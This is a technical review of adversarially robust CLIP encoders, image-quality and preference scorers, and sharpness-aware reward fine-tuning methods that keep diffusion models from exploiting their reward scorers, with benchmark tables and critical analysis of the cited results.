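CLIP-JEM does better at following prompts. On T2I-CompBench, which tests whether objects have the requested colours, shapes, textures and relationships, the largest version averaged 0.400, compared with 0.368 for Stable Diffusion 2. This result is more convincing than the CLIP similarities because the colour, shape and texture tests use a different vision-language model to answer questions about the image. CLIP-JEM was weak on spatial relationships (0.084 against 0.134), which ordinary CLIP also handles badly,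 and robust training does not supply knowledge that the original scorer lacked.

A later project extended the combination of adversarial training and an energy objective to larger images, using object classes instead of text. *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training* (2025) attributes the failure of earlier joint energy models at high resolution to unstable sampling during training. The published version, *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin et al.), reports that its model, a single network that both classifies and generates images, surpasses ADM-G, Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier-guided diffusion model, on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels.

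### CLIP-JEM as a guide and as a metric

Ganz and Elad also used CLIP-JEM to guide diffusion models that had learned from ImageNet without labels or captions. At each of 25 sampling steps, they changed the estimate of the finished image:

x̂₀ ← x̂₀ + s · ∇(CLIP-JEM similarity of x̂₀ and the text)

The guided images matched the prompts, while the same random seeds without guidance gave unrelated pictures. The only evidence is example images, compared only with unguided ones, so it doesn't show whether CLIP-JEM guides better than ordinary CLIP or what happens to image quality as s increases.

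The test of CLIP-JEM as an evaluation metric uses a benchmark for text-based photo editing and compares three kinds of image: edits by Imagic, the original photographs, and pure noise. A good metric should score the edits highest and the noise lowest. Adversarial attacks changed each colour value by at most 2/255, lowering the scores of the edits and raising those of the other two.

| Images | CLIP | CLIP, attacked | CLIP-JEM | CLIP-JEM, attacked |
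|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagic's edits | 0.3031 | 0.2053 | 0.2016 | 0.1951 |
| Photographs without an edit | 0.2740 | 0.3547 | 0.1811 | 0.1866 |
| Noise | 0.2033 | 0.3037 | 0.0905 | 0.0959 |

Ordinary CLIP scores attacked noise slightly higher than unattacked real edits. Under CLIP-JEM, the attack raises the score of noise by only 0.0054, and noise, originals and edits stay in the correct order. However, the scores of attacked edits and attacked originals differ by only 0.0085.

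CLIP-JEM also responded more sensibly to ordinary noise. When Ganz and Elad blended random noise into Imagic's edits, ordinary CLIP gave the noisier versions higher scores up to a mixing level of 0.45, whereas CLIP-JEM's score fell as the noise increased. They attribute this to the energy objective, which is plausible, but they did not test CLIPAG the same way.

An attack of 2/255 is also a mild test for a scorer meant to be optimized against, because fine-tuning a generator can change its images far more than that. A harder test would have been to optimize images against CLIP-JEM for many steps and ask people whether the highest-scoring ones were the best.

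### Robust CLIP and modern diffusion models

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to use an adversarially trained CLIP image encoder to guide or fine-tune a modern text-to-image diffusion model. The 2025 paper on the grey-image experiments lists guidance of generative models as future work. *Efficient and Training-Free Single-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) still guides with CLIP but lets the gradient change only a chosen fraction of the pixels at each step.

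In the nearest modern use of a robust CLIP, the model encodes the prompt rather than scoring the image. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, adversarially trained CLIP's text encoder against single-character changes and put it into Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. When an attacker altered one or more characters in a caption, SDXL's images matched the original caption better with the robust encoder than with the ordinary one. Robust training also made the text encoder easier to invert. When they searched for a text that would reproduce a given text vector, they recovered 46.4% of the original words with the robust ViT-L/14 and 34.4% with the ordinary one.

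One reason for the gap is the difficulty of training a robust scorer. Kim and Sim consider a robust reward model impractical for human preferences because it would need a highly expressive network and a large amount of labelled data. This objection is reasonable for a preference scorer trained from scratch, but weaker for scorers that build on CLIP's image vectors, because FARE needs only images and keeps the new vectors close to the old ones. The LAION aesthetic predictor is a fixed linear function of the vectors from OpenAI's ViT-L/14, and a FARE version of that encoder already exists. Researchers could therefore put the existing predictor on top of the robust encoder and repeat the DRaFT experiment, provided that the predictor's ratings remain accurate with the new vectors.

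## Whether robust CLIP models judge images less accurately

Putting the LAION aesthetic predictor on top of a robust CLIP encoder makes sense only if that encoder still distinguishes images well. Adversarial training usually makes image classifiers less accurate, and robust CLIP models are worse at identifying what an image shows, but they better match human judgments of which images look alike. Image-quality scorers, whose task is closer to aesthetic judgment, lost a little accuracy when researchers made them more robust.

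### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each example belongs to class +1 or class −1 with equal probability, and has two kinds of features:

- one reliable feature, which equals the class 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise
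- d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +η for class +1 or −η for class −1

When d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature gives the right class only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign is right 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training therefore produces a classifier that relies on the weak features.

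An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 (2η) can move the mean of the average from 0.03 to −0.03 for an example of class +1, which reduces accuracy from 99.9% to 0.1%. The same change cannot reverse the reliable feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

Combining the two kinds of features does not avoid the problem. After the attack, an example whose reliable feature is correct looks just like an unaltered example of the other class whose reliable feature is wrong, so a classifier can get the first right only by misjudging the second. Such misleading unaltered examples make up 5% of the data. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes errors on 1% of the data, so it can misjudge at most a fifth of them. It therefore gets at most a fifth of the attacked examples with a correct reliable feature right. These are 95% of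 all attacked examples, which limits its accuracy under attack to 0.95 × 20% = 19%. Attacked examples whose reliable feature is wrong cannot raise this limit, because getting them right would require many more errors on unaltered data. For a classifier with 96% accuracy, the limit is 76%.

More training data would not help, because the weak features carry real information. But an optimizer can exploit them just as an attacker can, so the classifier with 95% accuracy would be the better optimization target.

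### TeCoA and FARE

Most robust CLIP models come from fine-tuning the image encoder with one of two losses. TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training) uses CLIP as an ImageNet classifier. It writes a text such as "A photo of a dog" for each class k, and compares an attacked image with all of these texts. If s is CLIP similarity and y the correct class, the loss is

max over δ of −log( exp(s(x + δ, text y)) / Σₖ exp(s(x + δ, text k)) )

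The other loss is FARE, from the last section, which uses no text and ties the new image vectors to the original ones.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, introduced FARE to correct two weaknesses of TeCoA. TeCoA's loss involves only the ImageNet class names, so training can distort an image's similarity to any other text. It also depends only on the direction of the image vector, so the vector's length can change arbitrarily, which matters for language models that take the whole vector as input. FARE limits both kinds of drift. If v₀ and v are the original and new vectors of an image, its similarity to any text changes by at most

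2 ‖v − v₀‖ / ‖v₀‖

Both methods require little computation. Schlarmann and colleagues trained for two passes through ImageNet, which took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. TeCoA's developers originally used weak two-step attacks, but *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) notes that ten-step attacks and a different optimizer gave better results, and most later comparisons use these settings.

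### Choosing the more similar image

In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues tested these encoders on human judgments of similarity. In each trial, people had seen a reference image and two others, and had chosen which of the two was closer to the reference. CLIP picks the image whose vector has the higher cosine similarity to the reference image's vector. Random guessing would match the human choice half the time.

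The trials came from two datasets. NIGHTS contains high-resolution generated images that differ in features such as pose, perspective, colour and the number of objects. BAPPS contains 64 × 64 pixel patches from real photographs, damaged in various ways, and the task is to choose which damaged patch is closer to the original. The attacks changed each colour value of the reference image by at most 4/255 to make the model choose wrongly.

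| Model | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 85.1% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 0.0% |
| The same, with FARE | 91.1% | 71.8% | 74.1% | 20.3% |
| The same, with TeCoA | 91.0% | 79.1% | 74.1% | 29.2% |
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| LipSim | 86.6% | 8.6% | 74.2% | 1.1% |
| LipSim, tuned for robustness | 85.1% | 32.8% | 73.1% | 7.0% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 72.8% | 7.0% |

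Robust training made CLIP more accurate both on unaltered images and under attack. The same happened with all four CLIP encoders that Croce and colleagues tested, which gained 3 to 8 percentage points. On BAPPS, however, even the better robust model still chooses wrongly in most attacked trials.

The lower rows show methods built specifically to measure similarity. DreamSim combines three large encoders fine-tuned on NIGHTS. LipSim was trained to imitate DreamSim, using a network that guarantees the change in its output vector is never longer than the change in the image. LipSim is 9.6 points less accurate than DreamSim on NIGHTS. The guarantee seems to lower accuracy there, though the difference in architecture may account for part of the gap. On BAPPS, LipSim is slightly more accurate than DreamSim.

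R-LPIPS is an adversarially trained version of LPIPS, the learned similarity measure from the section on robust classifiers. It does badly on NIGHTS, but it uses AlexNet, a much older and smaller network, and was trained on BAPPS. Croce and colleagues don't compare it with ordinary LPIPS, so their results don't show how much of the weakness comes from robust training.

### Losses in classification and retrieval

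The same encoders do lose accuracy, as expected, when they have to name what an image shows. In zero-shot classification, CLIP picks the class whose text is most similar to the image, without training on that set of classes. The table combines results from Croce and colleagues for ViT-B/32 and from Schlarmann and colleagues for the larger ViT-L/14. The bound is the largest change to each colour value during training.

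| Encoder | Training | Bound | ImageNet | Average of 13 other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | Ordinary | – | 66.1% | 70.4% |
| ViT-B/32 | FARE | 4/255 | 55.4% | 53.8% |
| ViT-B/32 | TeCoA | 4/255 | 58.3% | 46.8% |
| ViT-L/14 | Ordinary | – | 74.9% | 73.1% |
| ViT-L/14 | FARE | 2/255 | 74.2% | 67.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | FARE | 4/255 | 70.4% | 61.1% |
| ViT-L/14 | TeCoA | 2/255 | 80.2% | 60.0% |
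| ViT-L/14 | TeCoA | 4/255 | 75.2% | 54.2% |

The ViT-B/32 encoder that gained 6 points on NIGHTS through FARE lost almost 17 points on the 13 datasets. With ViT-L/14, halving the bound reduced FARE's drop from 12 points to 6. TeCoA does better than FARE on ImageNet because it was trained on the ImageNet labels, but it does worse on average across the other datasets, as one would expect from a training loss that protects only ImageNet's class names.

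The change in accuracy varied widely around this average from dataset to dataset. With FARE at 2/255, accuracy rose slightly on Caltech's collection of everyday objects (from 83.3% to 84.8%) and fell slightly on pet breeds (from 93.2% to 91.1%). It fell more on car models (from 77.9% to 70.5%) and most on satellite images (from 62.6% to 25.4%). Similar car models often differ only in small details, and satellite images look very unlike the ImageNet photographs used for the robust training.

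The loss also appears when the encoders compare images only with other images. Croce and colleagues had them search a collection for photographs of the same Paris landmark. A ConvNeXt encoder's mean average precision, which is high when the correct photographs come first, fell from 74.6 to 64.1 with FARE and 58.8 with TeCoA.

Training for longer may reduce the loss of accuracy. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) attributes the large losses to short fine-tuning and reports that a CLIP model trained on attacked images from the start keeps its zero-shot accuracy. Much of the later research still fine-tunes existing models and, like FARE, keeps them close to the original. For example, *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) limits how far an image's vector can drift, by an amount that depends on the image.

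### Why similarity judgments improved

In the example from Tsipras and colleagues, the weak features help with the same task the classifier is trained and tested on. CLIP was trained to match images with captions, not to imitate human judgments of similarity. Fine cues that help it find the right caption may have little to do with whether two pictures look alike to a person. If so, suppressing those cues makes its similarity judgments less noisy, even though it also removes information that is useful for classification.

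Croce and colleagues similarly expect robust training to emphasize features with a visible meaning, and point out that robust networks, like people, rely more on shape than on texture.

Their fine-tuning results fit this explanation. After a little ordinary training on NIGHTS, the standard ViT-B/32 encoder reached 94.8% accuracy and the FARE version 95.3%. Before this training, the standard encoder already contained nearly all the necessary information, but its vectors gave too much weight to other things. Under attack, the fine-tuned standard encoder still chose correctly only 0.5% of the time, compared with 80.8% for the FARE version.

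The improvement also depends on the kind of similarity. On THINGS, a dataset in which people pick the odd one out of three objects, a ConvNeXt encoder scored 50.7% with ordinary training, 51.2% with FARE and 48.1% with TeCoA, which had been the best of the three on NIGHTS.

### Accuracy and the images an optimizer finds

All these accuracy tests use photographs, images generated in the ordinary way, or slightly altered copies of either. In text inversion, the grey-image experiment from the last section, optimizing for a high score produced mostly noise with standard CLIP and recognizable subjects with robust CLIP. Croce and colleagues allowed a total change of length 100 in that experiment. Spread evenly, that is about 66/255 for each colour value, 16 times the bound used in training.

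Reconstructions of the same photograph from its robust image vector, each started from different random noise, differed mainly in small shifts or left–right reversals, which a person would also consider unimportant. So a robust encoder can be a much better target for an optimizer even if it is worse at telling cars apart.

### From similarity to quality and preference

Similarity is an imperfect substitute for aesthetic judgment. Two photographs of the same street can be very similar even if one is beautifully lit and the other dull, and an aesthetic scorer has to rate each without a reference. BAPPS is closer to aesthetic judgment because it concerns visible damage, although it always provides the undamaged original for comparison. On BAPPS, FARE raised ViT-B/32's accuracy from 61.1% to 70.8% on images with artificially added colour and from 58.6% to 65.0% on deblurred images, but left it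 unchanged at 78.2% on traditional distortions.

A closer substitute is no-reference image quality assessment, in which a scorer predicts people's ratings of a single photograph. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on No-Reference Image Quality Models* (2024) made four such scorers more robust by adding a penalty to the training loss:

λ · ( (f(x + h · sign ∇f(x)) − f(x)) / h )²

Here f is the score and h is a small step. For the linear scorer in the introduction, the fraction equals the sum of the absolute weights. This sum determines how much an invisible change can add to the score. The table gives the rank correlation between scores and human ratings before and after a one-step attack.

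| Scorer | Ordinary | With penalty | Ordinary, attacked | With penalty, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperIQA | 0.899 | 0.859 | 0.021 | 0.810 |
| DBCNN | 0.866 | 0.856 | −0.318 | 0.200 |
| LinearityIQA | 0.832 | 0.820 | −0.375 | −0.347 |
| MANIQA | 0.876 | 0.871 | 0.417 | 0.772 |

Accuracy losses on unaltered images are small, but the gains in robustness vary greatly. HyperIQA lost the most accuracy and gained the most robustness, while LinearityIQA's scores for attacked images still correlated negatively with human ratings. *Robustness as Architecture* (2025) reports a loss of less than 1% from changing the design of a quality scorer's network and then briefly fine-tuning it.

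Adversarial training is harder for quality scorers than for classifiers because an attack that leaves a photograph's class unchanged may still make it look slightly worse, so its original rating is no longer quite right. Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of Image Quality*, therefore lowered the training rating according to how much the attack had changed the image. Of the attack bounds they tried with two scorers, the smallest, 2/255, worked best overall. Larger bounds gave better agreement with human ratings on unaltered images but less general robustness, the reverse of the usual trade-off.

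They also tested simpler defences that alter the image before scoring it. Without a defence, the average rank correlation over seven scorers was 0.748 on ordinary images and 0.453 on attacked ones. Mirroring the image raised the correlation on attacked images to 0.710, but it fell to 0.356 when the attacker accounted for the mirroring. With random noise added instead, the correlation on attacked images was 0.693, and 0.567 when the attacker accounted for the noise. The noise lowered the correlation on ordinary images only to 0.707. The results where the attacker accounts for the defence matter more for generators, because an optimizer that follows the score gradient automatically accounts for any differentiable defence.

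Few accuracy figures, if any, seem to exist for adversarially trained aesthetic or preference scorers. The preference model in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* learned from images with noise and random changes in brightness, contrast and saturation. The colour changes could make the model rely less on vivid colours as a shortcut, but they are random, whereas adversarial training uses changes chosen to fool the scorer.

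The losses in classification accuracy suggest that a preference scorer could become less accurate if it were made robust, because it must also judge whether an image fits its prompt. FARE could still be applied directly to the image encoders of HPSv2 and PickScore, since it needs no new human preference data. Both scorers use the ViT-H/14 architecture, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues have already trained a robust version of the original CLIP encoder with that architecture.

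The LAION aesthetic predictor doesn't use a prompt, so the similarity and quality results are more relevant to it. FARE's limit on changes in similarity also holds for the predictor's direction w, because the proof works for any fixed direction, not only a text's. But the limit can be loose. If an image vector has length 10 and moves by 0.5, its cosine with w can change by up to 0.1, which is large when a photograph and a matching text typically have a cosine of about 0.3. A direct test would be to run the predictor on photographs that people have rated, with the original encoder and then the robust one, and compare how well each set of scores matches the ratings.

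## Flattening a preference scorer during fine-tuning

A robust encoder requires new training, however brief, but Kim and Sim leave the scorer as it is and change where the optimizer computes the scorer's gradient. Their method, Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning (RSA-FT), treats the generator as an attacker that looks for small image changes with large effects on the score. Adding RSA-FT to four existing fine-tuning methods raised both the training score and the held-out scores, but it's less clear that blocking exploits caused the gains.

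### The lowest score nearby

RSA-FT replaces an image's score by the lowest score within a small distance ρ:

r̃(x) = min over ‖δ‖ < ρ of r(x + δ)

An image has a high flattened score only if all its close neighbours score well too. Finding the exact minimum would take many steps, so Kim and Sim take one step of length ρ against the score gradient:

r̃(x) ≈ r( x − ρ ∇r(x) / ‖∇r(x)‖ )

The generator then learns from the gradient at this slightly lower-scoring image. Kim and Sim call the average drop, r(x) − r̃(x), the reward sharpness. For a very small ρ, the drop is about ρ‖∇r(x)‖, so the flattened score is roughly the ordinary score minus a penalty for steepness.

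A made-up score along a line shows the effect. The score at each point x is the higher of a broad hill, 6 − 0.5|x|, and a narrow spike, 8 − 40|x − 4|. At x = 3.95, the slope is +40, so an ordinary optimizer climbs to the top of the spike. With ρ = 0.2, the optimizer instead uses the slope at x = 3.75, which is −0.5, and moves back towards the top of the hill.

The table adds a second broad hill, 7 − 0.5|x + 10|, to stand for a style that the scorer overrates.

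| Peak | Ordinary score | Flattened, ρ = 0.02 | Flattened, ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad hill at x = 0 | 6.00 | 5.99 | 5.90 |
| Narrow spike at x = 4 | 8.00 | 7.20 | 3.90 |
| Overrated style at x = −10 | 7.00 | 6.99 | 6.90 |

Flattening removes the spike if the radius is large enough, but the overrated style still scores higher than the better hill at either radius. Liang and colleagues observe that generators trained on preference scorers often collapse to recurring styles, colours or visual templates. A small change to an image leaves its style intact, so these shortcuts are probably more like broad hills than spikes.

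Flattening, like randomized smoothing, leaves the gradient of the linear scorer from the introduction unchanged. If r(x) = w · x + b, the flattened score is r(x) − ρ‖w‖. This lowers every score by the same amount, so the invisible pattern still adds 0.59.

### Perturbing the generator's weights

Kim and Sim apply the same idea to the generator's weights θ. They compute the small weight change that lowers the score fastest,

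ε = −ρ_w ∇_θ r / ‖∇_θ r‖

and generate the image again with weights θ + ε. They then compute the gradient there and use it to update the original weights. This is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training technique that other researchers developed to help networks generalize. The full method combines both changes:

maximize over θ: E[ r( x₀(θ + ε) + δ ) ]

where x₀(θ + ε) is the image sampled with the altered weights and δ is the small step against the score gradient. Each update needs two rounds of sampling and backpropagation, which roughly doubles the computation.

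Kim and Sim tried radii of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and found 0.01 best for both the image and the weights. This is a very small radius for the image if the program, like the formula, measures the Euclidean length of the whole change. Spread evenly over the 786,432 colour values of a 512 × 512 image, a change of that length alters each value by about 0.00001 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about 350 times smaller than the smallest step in an ordinary image file, and also about 350 times smaller per value than the bound in CLIPAG's adversarial training. Flattening at this radius would then remove only extremely narrow spikes in the score.

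### Sharpness and held-out scores

To test whether sharpness goes with poor images, Kim and Sim fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with DRaFT and measured sharpness during training. They used PickScore and ImageReward in place of human judgments. Sharpness correlated at −0.802 with PickScore and −0.669 with ImageReward, so these held-out scores tended to be lower when the HPSv2 score was steeper around the generated images.

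Sharpness and PickScore could both follow training time. If sharpness has a correlation of 0.9 with the number of training steps and PickScore has one of −0.9, the shared trend alone produces a correlation of 0.9 × (−0.9) = −0.81 between them, even if sharpness does no harm. Over-optimization does tend to grow with training. *DiT-Air* (2025) used early stopping in a similar fine-tuning run because HPSv2 sometimes gave poor images very high scores.

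Comparing images from the same training step would rule out training time as the reason the sharper ones were worse. Kim and Sim do not report this comparison. They also chose the one-step measure of sharpness partly because it correlated best with the held-out scores, which makes the correlations look somewhat stronger than they would in an independent test. Fine-tuning with a flattened score is better evidence because it changes the sharpness deliberately.

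### Four methods with and without flattening

Kim and Sim re-ran four methods that carry the score gradient back into the generator. They differ mainly in which sampling steps they train:

- DRaFT-LV trains the last step, using extra noisy copies of the finished image.
- AlignProp trains a random number of steps. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, introduced it after finding that a gradient through all the steps made the generator produce the same image for every prompt within two epochs.
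- ReFL, from the ImageReward project, stops sampling at a random late step, estimates the finished image and trains only that step.
- DRTune trains a few evenly spaced steps, including early ones. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, kept its gradients from exploding by blocking the path through the denoiser's input.

The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the HPD prompts, the test prompts that accompany HPSv2. HPSv2 was the training reward, and HPSv2.1 is its updated version.

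| Method | HPSv2.1 | Flattened | PickScore | Flattened | ImageReward | Flattened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 23.57 | – | 20.55 | – | −0.069 | – |
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 | 28.28 | 20.67 | 20.91 | 0.126 | 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 32.02 | 20.21 | 21.53 | 0.032 | 0.528 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 35.81 | 21.96 | 22.13 | 0.794 | 0.932 |
| DRTune | 34.93 | 35.57 | 21.91 | 21.92 | 0.842 | 0.903 |

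The last two ImageReward results come from Kim and Sim's comparison of the method's parts, because their main table seems to contain errors. The main table gives DRTune with flattening a score of 1.452, a gain of 0.61, while the text gives 0.903, a gain of 0.061. A misplaced decimal point would explain the difference. The same error appears in the results for DrawBench, another set of prompts, where a rise from 0.477 to 0.540 is printed as a gain of 0.63. For ReFL, the main table has 0.903 instead of 0.932.

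Flattening helped AlignProp most, adding 7.09 points on HPSv2.1, 1.32 on PickScore and 0.496 on ImageReward. Ordinary AlignProp had lowered PickScore, but with flattening the score ended above its starting value. The other methods gained much less, and DRTune's PickScore hardly changed.

Kim and Sim also tested the two kinds of flattening separately. With AlignProp, HPSv2.1 reached 30.98 with image changes alone and 31.56 with weight changes alone, so either one provides most of the benefit. With DRTune, weight changes alone slightly lowered HPSv2.1, from 34.93 to 34.81, and each kind alone lowered PickScore from 21.91 to 21.83. Combining them gave the highest HPSv2.1 score for all four methods, but the combined gain clearly exceeded the sum of the separate gains only with DRTune.

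### Larger generators and human ratings

Flattening also raised the average scores of larger generators. These are the results for SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) on the HPD prompts:

| Generator and method | HPSv2.1 | Flattened | PickScore | Flattened | ImageReward | Flattened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, no fine-tuning | 28.92 | – | 22.56 | – | 0.921 | – |
| SDXL, ReFL | 31.21 | 32.66 | 22.66 | 23.08 | 1.039 | 1.111 |
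| SDXL, DRTune | 32.36 | 33.74 | 22.78 | 22.94 | 1.095 | 1.208 |
| SD3, no fine-tuning | 30.48 | – | 22.40 | – | 1.123 | – |
| SD3, ReFL | 31.22 | 31.43 | 22.37 | 22.41 | 1.151 | 1.168 |
| SD3, DRTune | 31.31 | 31.86 | 22.33 | 22.41 | 1.162 | 1.212 |

Based on the scores in the paper's SD3 table, flattening added only 0.21 to ReFL's HPSv2.1 score and 0.55 to DRTune's. The table lists these gains as 1.45 and 1.38, the same figures as in the SDXL table. On FLUX.1-dev, flattening added 0.16 to ReFL's HPSv2.1 score and 0.26 to DRTune's.

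Differences this small are hard to interpret without repeated runs, which Kim and Sim do not report. Changing the radius can shift the score by about as much. With DRTune on SD3, an image radius of 0.1 gave an HPSv2.1 score of 31.20, below the 31.31 of ordinary DRTune, while 0.01 gave 31.50. Kim and Sim chose the radii using the same test prompts they used for the reported SD3 results and did not tune the original methods' settings, which gives flattening a small advantage in the comparison.

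The human study provides some independent support. Seventeen people compared images from the ordinary and flattened versions of ReFL and DRTune on SDXL and SD3. Across the four comparisons, Kim and Sim report that participants chose the flattened version 57.2% to 65.4% of the time for visual quality and 56.9% to 67.9% of the time for matching the text. They caution that the study is too small for firm conclusions. It also did not test AlignProp on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had by far the largest gain in scores.

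People may have liked the changes more than PickScore predicts. PickScore's training formula turns a score lead of d into a predicted preference of 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). If the averages in the table are on that scale, the SD3 leads of 0.04 and 0.08 correspond to predicted preferences of only 51% and 52%.

### Better optimization or fewer exploits

In every comparison, the flattened version of a method reached a higher training score (HPSv2.1) than the ordinary version. If flattening only blocked exploits, the training score would probably have fallen or stayed level while the held-out scores rose. Flattening may therefore also help the optimizer, especially where the ordinary version was learning slowly.

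Earlier results suggest that the re-run of AlignProp was learning slowly. In 2024, Wu and colleagues trained the same generator on HPSv2.1, with the same batch size and learning rate, and measured the score on prompts from the same benchmark.

| Method | 2024, ordinary | 2026, ordinary | 2026, flattened |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT-LV | 39.02 | 26.87 | 28.28 |
| AlignProp | 34.04 | 24.93 | 32.02 |
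| ReFL, better of two versions | 39.43 | 34.95 | 35.81 |
| DRTune | 40.63 | 34.93 | 35.57 |

Every ordinary method scored higher in 2024 than its flattened version did in 2026. One likely reason is that Wu and colleagues used LoRA weights with an inner dimension of 128 rather than the 4 used in the re-runs, so the optimizer had many more weights to adjust. Training length also differed. Wu and colleagues trained each method for two hours on four GPUs, while Kim and Sim ran 2,500 steps.

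The higher scores do not prove that the images were better. When Wu and colleagues used DRTune to train on the LAION aesthetic predictor, the average score reached 10.36, although the people who supplied the ratings could give at most 10. They warn that an over-optimized image can score very high and look worse. But AlignProp can also improve images without flattening. When Prabhudesai and colleagues trained it on HPSv2, people preferred its image quality to that of the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 79.2% of 500 responses. The weak 2026 baseline therefore poorly represents ordinary AlignProp.

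A rough calculation helps slightly to distinguish the two explanations. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, ordinary ReFL raised HPSv2.1 by 11.38 points and PickScore by 1.41. If PickScore and ImageReward rose in proportion to HPSv2.1, a generator with flattened AlignProp's HPSv2.1 score of 32.02 would score about 21.60 on PickScore and 0.57 on ImageReward. Flattened AlignProp scores 21.53 and 0.528, about what one would expect from an ordinary method that raised HPSv2.1 by the same amount without training on the other two scorers.

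The larger generators provide better evidence that flattening blocks exploits. On SD3, ordinary DRTune raised HPSv2.1 by 0.83 but lowered PickScore by 0.07. Flattening raised HPSv2.1 by a further 0.55 and PickScore by 0.08. More optimization of the same kind would probably have lowered PickScore again, so flattening seems to have improved the direction of optimization. On SDXL, ordinary ReFL raised HPSv2.1 by 2.29 and PickScore by only 0.10, and flattening raised them by a further 1.45 and 0.42. The differences on SD3 are tiny, but both generators show the same pattern.

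The weight changes could help for a reason unrelated to the scorer. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Flatness in Generative Models* that diffusion models whose loss changes little under small weight changes have less exposure bias, the build-up of errors in the noise estimates during sampling. They studied ordinary generative models, with no preference scorer to exploit. A useful control would move the weights the same distance in a random direction and compare all versions at equal HPSv2.1 scores.

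### Flaws that the held-out scorers can miss

ImageReward is a better check here than PickScore, because PickScore is so closely related to HPSv2. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) notes that ImageReward also puts more weight on whether the image matches the text.

Even so, the scorers may share biases. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) tested this in image inpainting, where a model fills in a missing part of a picture, by using different scorers to select training examples and then evaluating the resulting models. With one generator, FLUX.1 Fill, the model trained on HPSv2's selections ranked first or second in 9 of 12 evaluations by public scorers, and GPT-4's judgments agreed. With another, BrushNet, the HPSv2-trained model ranked first or second in only 4 of 12, and GPT-4 largely preferred the model trained on PickScore's selections. The researchers suspect that HPSv2 and many other scorers share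 biases.

Scorers that rate one image at a time also fail to detect a loss of variety. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, the test of object colours, numbers and positions. Within 30 steps, the held-out ImageReward score rose from 0.84 to 1.12, while a measure of variety among images for the same prompt fell from 0.302 to 0.179. ImageReward then rose to about 1.2 while variety stayed low. Passaro and colleagues therefore report held-out scores but do not use them to measure reward hacking.

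Kim and Sim do not measure variety for a single prompt, but they do compare the fine-tuned generators' images with the original model's. Flattening lowered the FID between ReFL's images and the original model's from 76.36 to 48.70, but slightly raised DRTune's, from 88.82 to 92.92, so it does not reliably keep the generator close to the original model. Like any other fixed score, a flattened one can still lead to collapse without a penalty.

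### Flattening compared with a robust scorer

Kim and Sim chose flattening partly because they thought a robust preference scorer would need a lot of labelled data, but Croce and colleagues made CLIP encoders robust without labels. Adversarial training mainly protects a scorer near real images, while flattening tests the score around the images the generator is currently making, including ones unlike anything in the scorer's training data. But flattening can only search for a lower score within a small radius, and it adds computation to every fine-tuning run, whereas researchers could reuse a robust scorer.

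To compare ordinary HPSv2, flattened HPSv2 and HPSv2 with a FARE-trained encoder directly, researchers could fine-tune a copy of the same generator on each, then ask people to judge the images at several stages of training. Kim and Sim suggest two further variations: averaging the score over random noise instead of taking the minimum, and using a smoothed score in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needs only the value of the smoothed score, so the program could evaluate many altered copies of each image without backpropagating through them.

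## Restricting what the optimizer can change

Flattening changes the score, but another option is to keep the score and limit how the optimizer can change the image. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) made coarse changes easier than fine ones and got recognizable pictures from ordinary CLIP models without a generator. *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) let the optimizer change only the starting noise of a fixed generator, and people preferred the resulting images. But in later tests with one scorer at a time, ReNO often changed a person's apparent race and sexualized images of women.

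### Building an image from coarse and fine components

Direct Ascent Synthesis (DAS) writes an image of 224 × 224 pixels as a sum of components of different sizes:

image = ½ + ½ tanh( Σ enlarge(P_r) ), summed over sizes r from 1 to 224

P_r is a picture of r × r pixels, which the program enlarges to full size before adding it to the others. P₁ is a single colour that covers the whole image, while P₂₂₄ sets every pixel separately. The tanh function keeps the colour values between 0 and 1.

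In each of 100 steps, the program makes 32 copies of the image, shifts each copy by up to 56 pixels in each direction and adds random noise. It then changes all the components together to raise the copies' similarity to the prompt, averaged over three ordinary CLIP models. The shifts serve the same purpose as the random views in CLIPDraw. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) describes a similar use of random colour changes and noise.

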